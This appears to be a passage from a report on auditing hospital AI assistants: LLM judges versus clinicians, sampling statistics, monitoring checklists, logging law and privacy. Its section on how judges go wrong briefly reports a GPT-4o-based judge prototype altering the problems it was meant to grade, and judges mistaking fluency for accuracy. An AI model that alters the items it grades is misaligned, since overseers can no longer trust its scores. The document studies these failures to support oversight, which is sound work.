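An audit needs a grader to decide whether a citation supports a claim, whether a tool call used the right creatinine value, and whether two wordings mean the same thing. The grader can be a fixed rule, a clinician or an LLM judge. All three make mistakes, and an auditor who knows how often each one does can choose a suitable grader and work out how many cases to check.

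### Rules, clinicians and LLM judges

| Grader | What it can decide | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whether a query named the right patient, a cited record exists or a calculation is correct | Time to write and test it, then almost nothing per case | Fails sound work that its author did not foresee |
| Clinician | Whether an inference is defensible, an exception applies or an error could cause harm | Minutes to hours per case | Differs from colleagues, or judges with hindsight |
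| LLM judge | Whether a passage supports a claim or a report covers a required finding | Seconds to minutes per case | Favours fluent text, or misses errors that it would make itself |

Rules make sense for questions that the trace alone can answer, and CliniCARE-Bench uses them to score record numbers and retrieval coverage. When Chatrath and colleagues recomputed both scores over a full run of 750 cases, every value was unchanged. Rules can still be badly designed, like the one described earlier that withheld correct answers because it treated list numbering as unsupported figures.

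Clinicians can judge almost anything in a trace, but their time is scarce. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 100 summaries would take about 153 hours. Checking one dose against the chart is much quicker, but few hospitals could have clinicians review every answer.

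### How closely LLM judges match experts

LLM judges are attractive because they can read far more free text than clinicians can. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used them. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, judges and experts agreed 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

Raw agreement can overstate how well a judge detects errors. If 95% of claims are supported, a judge that labels every claim "supported" will agree with a clinician 95% of the time and never catch an error. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, with a median of 0.78. In one study, raw agreement of 80% corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59.

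Judges agreed with experts more often on narrow questions than on broad ones. A judge that checked 13,290 statements in hospital narratives against the record agreed with experts 89% of the time, compared with 73% for a judge that rated mental-health counselling. Agreement also depended on how it was counted. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but matched the majority 51% of the time. A hospital should ask which of these measures a vendor means by "agreement with experts".

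Li and colleagues also describe how judges go wrong. Some mistook fluency for accuracy or an assertive tone for competence. One prototype based on GPT-4o altered the matching problems it was meant to grade. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people on whether medical concepts were valid (a kappa of 0.78), but its kappa fell to 0.24 for concepts the researchers had altered. This drop is a particular concern for audits, which exist to catch statements that look right but have a detail wrong.

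A judge may also miss errors that are common in its own model family. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, so this could affect much of the published evidence. Many of the judges in the review are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a better judge may still miss the errors it shares with a system from the same family.

### Checking the reference verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench

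A benchmark also needs reference answers, which can be wrong. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, voted on the reference verdicts for CliniCARE-Bench. All three agreed on 556 of the 750 cases, and they split two to one on 183. In the other 11, each model gave a different verdict and clinicians decided.

Chatrath and colleagues then had clinicians review 75 cases, three from each scenario. The reviewers read the rules and the three models' reports, with the models' names hidden, and gave their own verdicts. Five cases had no majority verdict. In the other 70, the clinician agreed with the majority verdict 64 times (91%). The clinician agreed in all 46 cases where the models had been unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 (75%) where one model had dissented.

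Split votes made up 34% of the sample but only 25% of the benchmark. Weighting split and non-split votes by their shares of the benchmark gives an agreement of about 94%.

However, the reviewers worked from the models' reports and did not open the patient records. The researchers chose this design so that clinicians could spend their time on medical judgement rather than data extraction. If all three models had missed a crucial note, the clinician would probably have missed it too. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the models interpreted what they found as a clinician would, but weak evidence that they found everything.

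The same limitation affects the reviewers' tally of errors in the reports. Misapplied rules made up 38% of the errors they tagged, and missed evidence made up 24%. The 24% figure is probably too low, because reviewers could most easily notice missing evidence when another model's report happened to mention it.

Two clinicians independently gave verdicts on 25 cases, one from each scenario. They agreed on 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. The reference verdicts agreed more closely with each clinician (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) than the clinicians did with each other. This doesn't show that the models are better reviewers, because a majority of three opinions tends to fall between two individual readers and the sample is small. But relying on a single clinician is risky, since a different reviewer would have given a different verdict in about one case in five.

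### Regrading by a panel of judges

Chatrath and colleagues had GPT-5.5, the main judge, grade 200 reports twice on whether they covered the required findings, and the two passes agreed on 97.9% of 1,331 decisions. For the process rubric, five LLM judges each graded every trace three times. Each judge was consistent with itself, and average scores varied little between judges. But 16% of the criteria were contested because the judges disagreed on them, and the panel's overall kappa was about 0.65.

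An independent audit by experts found that the most contested criteria were poorly specified. One depended on an unstated time window for narrowing antibiotic treatment, and another on a heart-failure therapy whose use had changed over time. The team sent such criteria back to the experts for revision. When judges disagree, it is therefore worth checking whether the criterion is well specified before replacing a judge.

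These tests measure consistency, but five judges can agree on a wrong grade. They may also all be missing the same evidence. The benchmark's software cuts each tool result to 12,000 characters before a judge reads it, so no judge sees a laboratory value beyond that point. The software also splits the longest traces into pieces and counts a criterion as met if any piece supports it. A system with very long traces therefore has more chances both to earn credit and to be marked for a violation. A hospital that uses an LLM judge should find out how much of each trace the judge reads.

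### The model that graded itself

GPT-5.5's first place is open to doubt because the model also voted on the reference verdicts and served as the main judge. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and give several reasons to discount it. GPT-5.5's vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases. A program scores each verdict by comparing it with the reference, so this step needs no judge. The panel that regraded policy citations showed no sign of favouring models from a judge's own family. GPT-5.5 was the only judge of claim support, where OpenAI's systems took the top five places, but GPT-5.5 itself came fourth.

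The last argument would show if the judge favored its own reports, but not if it favored the way OpenAI's models write in general, because all five systems are OpenAI's and their scores lie within one percentage point of each other. A judge from another company would have to regrade the same reports to settle this, and the researchers leave that for future work.

The votes on the reference verdicts matter more for which system ranks first. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 5 by 0.5 percentage points, or about four cases out of 750. In the review, clinicians disagreed with a quarter of the verdicts on which the models had split. If that share holds for all 183 split votes, a clinician would disagree with about 46 reference verdicts, enough to reverse the order. The problem also applies to Opus 5, because its predecessor voted too. The benchmark supports placing both systems near the top more strongly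 than it supports placing either one first.

### Agreement on one criterion and on a whole case

A judge's agreement rate also depends on what counts as one decision. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the general web, so their figures are not clinical. LLM auditors explained why a search had failed and proposed a repair. DeepSeek V4 Flash then graded each repair against three to five expert-written criteria. To check this grader, a person graded 200 repairs without seeing its verdicts.

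The person and the model agreed on 91.6% of the 872 criteria, but they agreed on whether the repair passed in only 82.5% of the 200 cases. A repair had to meet every criterion to pass, so a single disagreement could change the result. Cases had an average of 4.4 criteria, so if disagreements were independent, about 68% of cases would have had none. Agreement on cases was higher than that partly because a disagreement on one criterion doesn't change the result when the repair fails on another.

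Defect-free accuracy is similarly sensitive. If a judge wrongly marks even a few prohibited shortcuts, the damage to that score can be considerable.

The model grader's fail verdicts were less reliable than its passes. The person rejected 4.2% of the criteria the model had passed, but accepted 27.0% of those it had failed. The two disagreed on 35 whole cases, but these disagreements nearly cancelled out, with the model passing 100 repairs and the person 107. A hospital could use a grader like this to get a fair estimate of an overall rate, but someone should check a failed case before blaming the system for it.

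Finding where a search went wrong was much harder than grading a repair. Even with the information that every search had failed, GPT-5.5 picked the exact step experts marked in only 38% of 1,243 traces when it read each trace once, which took about 39 seconds per trace. With three different readings and another call to weigh them against the evidence, it found the step in 45% of traces and took about 214 seconds per trace.

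On a smaller set of 300 traces, replacing that further call with a majority vote lowered the success rate from 49% to 44%. When judges disagree, rechecking the evidence seems to work better than counting votes. Only one expert labelled each trace, so some of the apparent failures may be reasonable differences of opinion.

### Choosing which answers to check

Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, 500 of which recommend a dose, and the hospital can review 200.

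Random sampling gives every answer the same chance of review, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in all 10,000. But a random sample of 200 would include only about ten dose recommendations, too few to learn much about the answers most likely to hurt someone.

**Risk-based sampling** deliberately includes more of the dangerous answers. The hospital might review 100 dose recommendations and 100 other answers. If it finds eight errors in the first group and one in the second, the plain average is 9 out of 200, or 4.5%. That is far too high as an estimate for the whole system, because dose recommendations make up half the sample but only 5% of the answers. Weighting each group by its true size gives

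(500 × 0.08 + 9,500 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 1.35%

This calculation works only if the hospital samples randomly within each group and knows how large the groups are.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, show how misleading a selected sample can be if its results aren't weighted. They audited the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of medical calculation questions. GPT-4 had helped produce the key. An AI agent recalculated each answer five times. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 questions themselves, chosen from those where the recalculated answer differed most from the key.

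The original key agreed with the physicians in only 20% of these 50 cases. That rate doesn't apply to the whole test set because the cases were chosen as the worst disagreements. For the whole set, the researchers estimate that at least 27% of the answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Reviewing the worst cases was a good use of the physicians' time because it confirmed that the key had serious errors. Those errors made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

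**Triggered sampling** selects cases for review after an event, such as a complaint, a pharmacist's correction or a conflict between two judges. Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges, or low confidence, as a signal for human review. Triggered reviews can reveal a serious fault quickly.

A hospital can't use complaints to estimate how often faults occur. If it receives 20 complaints in a month and confirms an error in 15, the 75% applies only to the complaints, not to all 10,000 answers given that month. There were at least 15 errors, but there may have been more, because a wrong dose that looks convincing may produce no complaint. The hospital also can't use the number of complaints to judge whether the system is getting worse. Complaints may double because errors have doubled, because more doctors use the assistant, or because someone has added a "report a problem"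 button.

### What finding no errors can rule out

Suppose reviewers check 187 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since a small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If the true rate is *p* and the claims are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a convenient approximation called the rule of three:

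upper limit ≈ 3 / *n* = 3 / 187 = 1.6%

If the true error rate were 1.6%, reviewers would still find no errors in about one sample out of 20. An assistant that makes 50,000 claims a month could therefore make about 800 errors in that time and still pass this audit. To lower the limit to 1%, reviewers would need to check 300 claims without finding an error, and to lower it to 0.1%, 3,000.

The same calculation applies to *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), which found no invented clinical facts in 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The upper limit on the share of letters with invented facts is therefore about 2.2%. That limit applies only under similar test conditions, and the prompts in this test supplied all the relevant clinical data. A system that has to search a chart for those data has more opportunities to make errors.

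The rule of three also holds only if the grader catches every error. If the reviewers miss one error in five, the upper limit for the 187 claims rises from 1.6% to 2.0%.

The assumption of independence often fails because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the assistant retrieves last year's creatinine, the creatinine, clearance and dose it reports may all be wrong. *TRACER* (2026) reports an audit of 153 claims from ten hourly reports on hospital patients. Three reports wrongly stated that the patient had received no medication during an hour, and each repeated the error in a second section. The six false claims counted in the audit therefore came from only three separate mistakes.

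Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same answer. If the 187 claims came from answers with five claims each and *r* were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 104 independent claims, and the upper limit would be 2.9%. In the extreme case where all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together, the reviewers have in effect checked only 37 answers, and the limit is about 8%. It is therefore better to spread the same number of claims over more answers.

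### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A hospital can check many more claims with an automatic detector, but the share of claims it flags is not the error rate. Some flags are false alarms, and the detector misses some errors. The correction needs two figures: sensitivity, the share of real errors that the detector flags, and specificity, the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that dates from 1978:

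true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the detector flags 11.8% of claims, and assume that its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.97. The true rate is then

(0.118 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.94 = 9.4%

In 1,000 claims, this means about 94 errors, of which the detector flags 91. It also flags 3% of the 906 sound claims, which adds 27 false alarms, for a total of 118 flags. Nearly a quarter of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies 97% of all claims correctly.

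The result depends heavily on the assumed specificity, because most claims are sound and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table holds the flagged rate at 11.8%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 11.3% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 9.4% |
| 0.97 | 0.93 | 5.3% |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | Below zero |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 11.4% |

A specificity of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with a flagged rate of 11.8%, because the corrected rate would be negative, which is impossible. A hospital that reports a corrected rate should say where its two figures came from.

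Ideally, an audit would measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity on its own claims, and it would need a fair number of them. If clinicians checked 200 sound claims and the detector wrongly flagged six, the measured specificity would be 0.97, but the true value could plausibly be between about 0.94 and 0.99. With that uncertainty alone, the true error rate could be between about 6% and 11%. Measuring sensitivity takes even more work because errors are rarer than sound claims. At a true error rate of 9.4%, clinicians would have to check more than 1,000 random claims to find 100 errors.

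The clinicians also have to check claims that the detector did not flag. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic verifier had rejected. Only 284 of them (47%) were real hallucinations, and 235 (39%) were the verifier's own mistakes. Reviewing rejected claims helps measure false alarms, but it can't show how many false claims the verifier accepted. Many of the 606 were repeats of the same claim in different runs. Grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations.

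A detector's sensitivity and specificity can change when the system it checks changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting for a judge's errors can fail if researchers measure those errors once and apply the figures to several models. For example, a detector that catches an old model's obvious fabrications may miss a new model's more plausible ones. The flagged rate would fall, and the hospital might conclude that the new model was safer unless clinicians had checked a new sample of its claims.

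## What monitoring and audit checklists contain

A hospital can't run every check on every answer, so it can use a checklist to settle in advance which checks to run, how often to run them and what to do when one fails. Of the five best-known checklists, two set out what researchers should report, two are proposals for hospitals, and one is guidance from a hospital accreditor and an industry coalition. None is law, and all contain little about sources, tool calls or must-change controls.

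### Where the checklists come from

TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting standard for research papers and does not cover what a hospital does afterwards. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study. Researchers who tested a rivaroxaban assistant would have to describe its intended users and the level of human oversight, name the model and version, and give the prompts, the settings and, for a closed commercial model, the date they ran it. They would also have to date the oldest and newest text in their training and evaluation data, but no item covers the edition of the drug label in the search index.

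DECIDE-AI (2022), also a reporting standard, covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI decision-support tool with real patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter in a governance handbook for academic medical centres, recommends it for the period between silent testing (when the system runs but nobody sees its output) and full use. Many of its items cover how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice, and what errors or harm followed. DECIDE-AI predates the spread of language models in hospitals and has no items on prompts or retrieved documents.

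Workum, van de Sande and colleagues (2025) propose the ACUTE mnemonic in *Bridging the gap*. It stands for Accurate, Consistent, semantically Unaltered (nothing added to or changed from the chart), Traceable and Ethical, the qualities a response should have. Accuracy includes agreement with the hospital's own protocol, which an answer can contradict even when it matches the national label. To check consistency, a tester repeats prompts and compares sessions and model versions. Workum and colleagues also add questions about governance, such as whether a dedicated team monitors the model. The list is short enough for a busy ward to use, but its developers call for others to validate it in a range of clinical settings.

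Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose monitoring a language model's capabilities, such as summarising or retrieving information, across all the tools that rely on them. Hospitals monitor each older prediction model, such as one for sepsis, for decline because it learns from one set of patients and tends to get worse as the patients change. A general language model never learned from the hospital's patients. Its faults are more likely to come from the prompt, outdated knowledge or the software around it, and the same fault can affect every task that uses the model.

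They illustrate this with three summarising tools that each occasionally leave something out. No single tool makes enough errors for anyone to see a pattern. The hospital pools the errors and finds that they happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and one change fixes all three tools.

Pooling can also hide a fault. If only the record assistant has a wrong date filter on its creatinine query, the error will barely change an average over ten retrieval tools. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need their own monitoring, and a tool that recommends doses seems to be one. They leave the frequency of checks and the thresholds for action to later work.

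*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is the most official of the five. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI is a membership group of health systems, companies and patient advocates. Their guidance is voluntary and covers all AI in a hospital, including scheduling and billing. It recommends that staff check a tool more often the more directly it informs decisions about patients. It also recommends that hospitals and vendors agree on how vendors will report model changes, so that the hospital can run an extra check.

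Two further steps have made the guidance more practical. In May, CHAI (2026) released governance playbooks covering eight areas, from AI policy to vendor management. In June, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification programme. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, the programme does not validate individual products. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) adds that it assesses whether the organisation has sound governance, not particular uses of AI. A certified hospital could still have an assistant that cites the wrong passages.

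### What each checklist asks for

In the table, "yes" means the document has an explicit item, and "partly" means it has a narrower or related one. The ACUTE column includes the governance questions that Workum and colleagues published with the mnemonic.

| Item | TRIPOD-LLM | DECIDE-AI | ACUTE | Capability-based monitoring | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
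| Model version | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logging | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Source currency | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Citation support | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tool permissions and errors | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Repeat-question tests | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Subgroup results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides and feedback | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
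| Incidents | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retesting after updates | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Named owner | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Shut-off rule | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

A hospital that combined all five would cover subgroups, incidents and responsibility well but would still have large gaps in its checks on evidence.

Citation support is the clearest gap. ACUTE includes questions on whether claims link to credible sources and whether the response reflects the chart. Kellogg and colleagues list faithfulness to the inputs as something to measure. But none of the five requires a reviewer to open the cited passage and compare it with the claim, the step at which most policy citations in CliniCARE-Bench had problems.

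Tool calls get even less attention. None of the five has an item on which tools the model may use or whether it passed them the right values, so an assistant that gave last year's creatinine to a working calculator could pass every item. DECIDE-AI covers malfunctions in supporting software, which would include a failed laboratory query if someone noticed it. Kellogg and colleagues mention tools mainly as a complication when staff look for the cause of a fault.

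Must-change controls are missing altogether, although ACUTE covers repeated prompts and capability-based monitoring covers stability when the prompt changes.

The Joint Commission and CHAI include a single line on making sure that AI tools rely on up-to-date data. It gives staff no method for finding a replaced label or a retracted article.

More specialised documents may fill some of these gaps. CHAI (2025) released testing frameworks for record search and clinical decision support that December, and it now also has one for agents. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for record search includes a measure of how accurately a system extracts medications, doses and laboratory results from notes. These frameworks are probably a better starting point for a record assistant than the general guidance. A hospital can turn to the playbooks for a shut-off rule. CHAI's *AI Governance in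 Community Health* (2026), a presentation that outlines them, advises setting criteria for withdrawing a tool and covers clinicians' ability to override it.

The same presentation describes how to rate a tool's risk, and the record assistant shows a weakness in the method. A tool that a professional uses as part of a broader clinical judgement gets a "high" risk rating for closeness to the patient, but a "low" one for human oversight if an expert always reviews the output before acting. The doctor who reads "clearance 54, dose 20 mg" has reviewed the output but can't see that the creatinine is a year old. The low rating would be more convincing if the review included the inputs.

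Researchers often skip even the items that are on the checklists. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which only nine described any monitoring after deployment and only five carried out subgroup audits planned in advance. In Zhao and colleagues' review of retrieval systems, 94 studies used human graders, but only 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Of the 41 that used an LLM judge, only 15 described any safeguard against its biases.

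Ferreira and Rosa also compare existing frameworks and give DECIDE-AI no credit for workflow and human factors, which seems too harsh given its items on user agreement and usability. Their proposed framework includes reproducibility across repeated runs and logs of prompts and outputs, both of which a trace auditor would want.

### An illustrative schedule for a record assistant

The schedule below is an illustration, not a published standard. It assumes an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a month, 500 of which include a dose, and clinicians who can review 50 answers a week. A hospital would need to set its own limits.

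| When | Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | Each retrieved record belongs to the open chart | One mismatch | Block the answer, alert the owner and file an incident |
| Every answer | Each tool call is on the approved list and returns without an error | One failure | Block an unapproved call; after an error, tell the doctor which data are missing |
| Every answer | Each citation points to an item in the trace | One that does not | Withhold the claim |
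| Every answer with a dose | The creatinine and weight are the latest in the chart and within the age limit | One value that fails | Show the dates and give no dose |
| Weekly | Clinicians review 25 dose recommendations and 25 other answers against their traces | One error that could cause serious harm | Switch off the affected function the same day |
| Weekly | The same review, for lesser defects | Six answers | Find the cause within a week |
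| Weekly | Software counts failed calls, overrides and complaints | Twice the average of the previous eight weeks | Read 20 of the traces concerned |
| Weekly | Staff compare the document index with current labels, guidelines and retraction notices | One outdated document | Replace it and list the answers that cited it |
| Weekly | Ten questions from a fixed panel on invented patients | One unexpected dose | Run the full panel |
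| Quarterly | The full panel of 100 questions, with repeats, rewordings and must-change controls | One dose that changes wrongly or fails to change | Switch off dosing advice until someone finds the cause |
| Quarterly | Defects by age group, sex, language and ward | A gap larger than chance would explain | Review more answers from that group |
| Quarterly | Clinicians regrade 100 claims that the LLM judge passed and 100 that it failed | More than five wrong passes | Stop relying on the judge's passes until staff have corrected it |
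| Before each change to the model, prompt or search | The full panel on the old and new versions | One new dose error | Keep the old version |
| For four weeks after each change | Twice the usual number of weekly reviews | As for the weekly reviews | Return to the old version |

The fixed rules that check every answer would catch an outdated creatinine result before the doctor saw a dose, but they would miss a bleeding history that the assistant left out. The weekly review therefore has to include the chart as well as the trace.

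The threshold of six limits false alarms. If 5% of reviewed answers have a lesser defect in normal weeks, a sample of 50 will contain 2.5 on average. By chance alone, four or more will turn up in about one week in four, and staff who investigate that often will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Six or more will turn up in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year.

A higher threshold makes the alarm slower. If the defect rate doubled to 10%, each week would have a 38% chance of reaching six defects, so the hospital would take between two and three weeks on average to notice. That delay is tolerable for a missing citation but far too long for a dangerous dose, which is why the schedule requires action after a single serious error.

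In a 13-week quarter, clinicians would review 325 of about 1,500 dose recommendations. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, or about 14 recommendations. Defect rates are harder to estimate for subgroups. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, the quarter's 650 reviews will include about 65 answers for these patients. That is too few to distinguish a defect rate of 5%, which would produce about three defects, from a rate of 10%, which would produce about six or seven. The hospital could instead add invented patients who need interpreters to the panel.

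Override rates are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation and Monitoring* points out that when clinicians often reject a tool's advice, either the advice is poor or the software presents good advice badly. A low rate doesn't show that the advice is good, because doctors may also accept bad advice, such as a 20 mg dose based on an old creatinine value.

The weekly panel questions help catch updates that vendors may not announce. The Joint Commission and CHAI rely on vendors to report changes, but Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may not know when a vendor has altered a model. Without the weekly run, an unannounced change made just after the quarterly panel could go unnoticed for almost three months.

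The schedule also needs to name one person, perhaps a senior pharmacist, who can switch off dosing advice without waiting for a committee, and a deputy to cover nights and weekends. Ideally, a different person approves switching it back on. The hospital can turn off dosing advice and leave record search running, which makes the decision easier. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends setting the criteria for withdrawal at deployment, before anyone has a reason to argue for an exception.

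Doctors must also be able to manage without the tool. Kellogg and colleagues worry that staff who lose practice will find it hard to take a faulty model offline, and they suggest that staff regularly do important tasks without AI. For rivaroxaban, that might mean calculating a few clearances by hand each month. Workum and colleagues also recommend keeping access to earlier versions of the model. A hospital would have to agree on this with its vendor beforehand.

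### What the law requires of logs

In the United States, the main duty comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal law that protects health information. Its audit-controls standard, section 164.312(b), requires hospitals to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient data. Another provision requires them to review such records regularly. The rule does not list the fields to record or mention prompts, retrieved passages or tool arguments. A log of who used the assistant, for which patient and when could satisfy much of the audit-controls standard, but nobody could reconstruct a dose from it. The rule requires hospitals to keep certain documentation, such as their security policies, for six years, but sets no separate period for raw logs.

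Joint Commission and CHAI list other HIPAA duties that affect a trace. A hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. It must also apply the "minimum necessary" standard, which limits data use and disclosure to what the purpose requires. This standard applies to the auditor too, because an audit is not treatment.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Decision-support software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Ferreira and Rosa's table of regulations assigns Articles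 9 to 15 to moderate-risk tools, which is misleading because those articles apply to high-risk systems.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to certain listed uses, including emergency triage, from 2 August 2026, and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the logging articles do not yet bind medical-device software in December 2026. A hospital with a triage tool needs to check the consolidated text, because the amended date for triage is up to 16 months later.

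The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which may include record assistants. Workum and colleagues treat software that informs decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment as a device. US law is narrower, and since 2016 it has exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not need to rely primarily on the software. Under its guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

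Claim support therefore also has some legal importance. A doctor can review the basis for 15 mg if the assistant displays the dated creatinine, the clearance and the label's dosing passage. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the assistant displays only the dose and a link to the label's first page.

Once a tool counts as a medical device, the FDA expects its maker to monitor it. The maker can get planned changes to a model authorised in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. *Evaluation and Monitoring* notes that, as of early 2025, the agency's broader guidance on the lifetime of AI-enabled devices was still a draft, and FDA guidance does not bind hospitals as a regulation would. The chapter also cites a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that requires health systems to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of decision-support tools, so the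 subgroup row in the schedule helps US hospitals meet a legal requirement.

### Full traces and patient privacy

A trace detailed enough to audit also copies part of the patient's record. In the Brussels system, each question can bring up to 50,000 characters of documents into the prompt. At 10,000 questions a month, full logging could copy up to 500 million characters of clinical notes. Much of that text would be irrelevant to the question. For example, an auditor checking a rivaroxaban dose might see a psychiatric history that the search also returned.

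Storing less data would be the simplest way to protect patients' privacy, but each omission limits what auditors can check. If the log leaves out the tool arguments, for example, they can't tell which creatinine value the calculator received. Logging pointers to the patient record avoids making a second copy of the data, but it works only if the old values remain available.

De-identification has the same problem. The Joint Commission and CHAI mention two routes under HIPAA. The first, Safe Harbor, removes a fixed list of identifiers, including nearly all dates more precise than a year, so an auditor could not tell this week's creatinine from one taken two months ago. Under the second, an expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. This can allow a hospital to shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between them.

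Workum and colleagues advise hospitals to sign contracts that prevent the company hosting the model from retaining patient data. This is sensible, but it means the vendor can't supply the trace after a complaint, so the hospital has to store it. If another company hosted an LLM judge, it would receive the same notes, and the hospital would need an agreement with that company too. Workum and colleagues also suggest reserving a right to audit how vendors use the data, but a hospital would have to add access to model versions and error logs.

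One workable compromise is to keep different parts of the trace for different periods. The periods below are again an illustration.

| What the hospital stores | Who can read it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, times, versions, tool names, errors and pointers to records | Audit staff | Six years |
| Full prompts, retrieved notes, tool arguments and results | The reviewer assigned to the case, with each access logged | 12 months |
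| Full traces linked to an incident or complaint | Investigators | Until the case and any legal claim end |
| Panel runs on invented patients | The whole monitoring team | As long as the system is in use |

Deleting the full text sooner reduces the damage from a data breach, but it also limits what the hospital can investigate. If the hospital deleted prompts after 90 days and a patient complained five months after a bleed, the remaining record would show that the assistant had called the clearance calculator but not what values it had used. Keeping everything for six years would solve that problem but leave much more sensitive text to protect. Twelve months is a compromise, and it exceeds the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act.

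Traces from tests with invented patients expose nobody's data, so a hospital can keep them indefinitely, share them with the vendor and let any judge read them. These tests can't replace the review of real answers, because real charts are muddled in ways that nobody would think to invent.

Access rules should protect staff as well as patients, because a trace records what a doctor didn't know and had to ask. If managers could browse these questions for performance reviews, doctors might stop using the hospital's assistant and use a private tool that leaves no trace.

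### Paperwork and patient safety

Critics argue that a hospital can satisfy a checklist by writing a policy, appointing a committee and building a dashboard without finding a single wrong dose. The objection has some merit when applied to the current guidance, which lists "Developing an AI dashboard" as a separate item, and to the Joint Commission's AI certification, which does not examine particular tools. DHInsights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that Hackensack Meridian, which in August became the first health system to earn the certification, said "every tool gets traced like a hospital survey". That sounds more thorough than a policy review, but tracing a tool through an organisation is different from examining the steps behind one answer.

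The work also takes money and clinicians' time. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will require substantial new investment, with continuous monitoring among the most demanding parts. In the illustrative schedule, the 50 weekly reviews for one assistant would take clinicians more than eight hours at ten minutes each. A small hospital may spend those hours filling in forms if that is what inspectors check. However, the same article notes that hospitals can add AI to their existing accreditation, incident reporting and risk management instead of building a separate bureaucracy.

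There is little direct evidence on whether AI checklists make patients safer. Ferreira and Rosa found that studies of language models in health care rarely reported direct safety outcomes, and a benefit from monitoring would be hard to show without them.

Surgical checklists are the best-known comparison, and their results are mixed. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. After Ontario made such checklists compulsory, a 2014 study of 101 hospitals there by Urbach and colleagues found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The Ontario hospitals started with fewer deaths, so they had less room to improve. Another common explanation is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without changing what they did, which critics fear will also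 happen with AI checklists.

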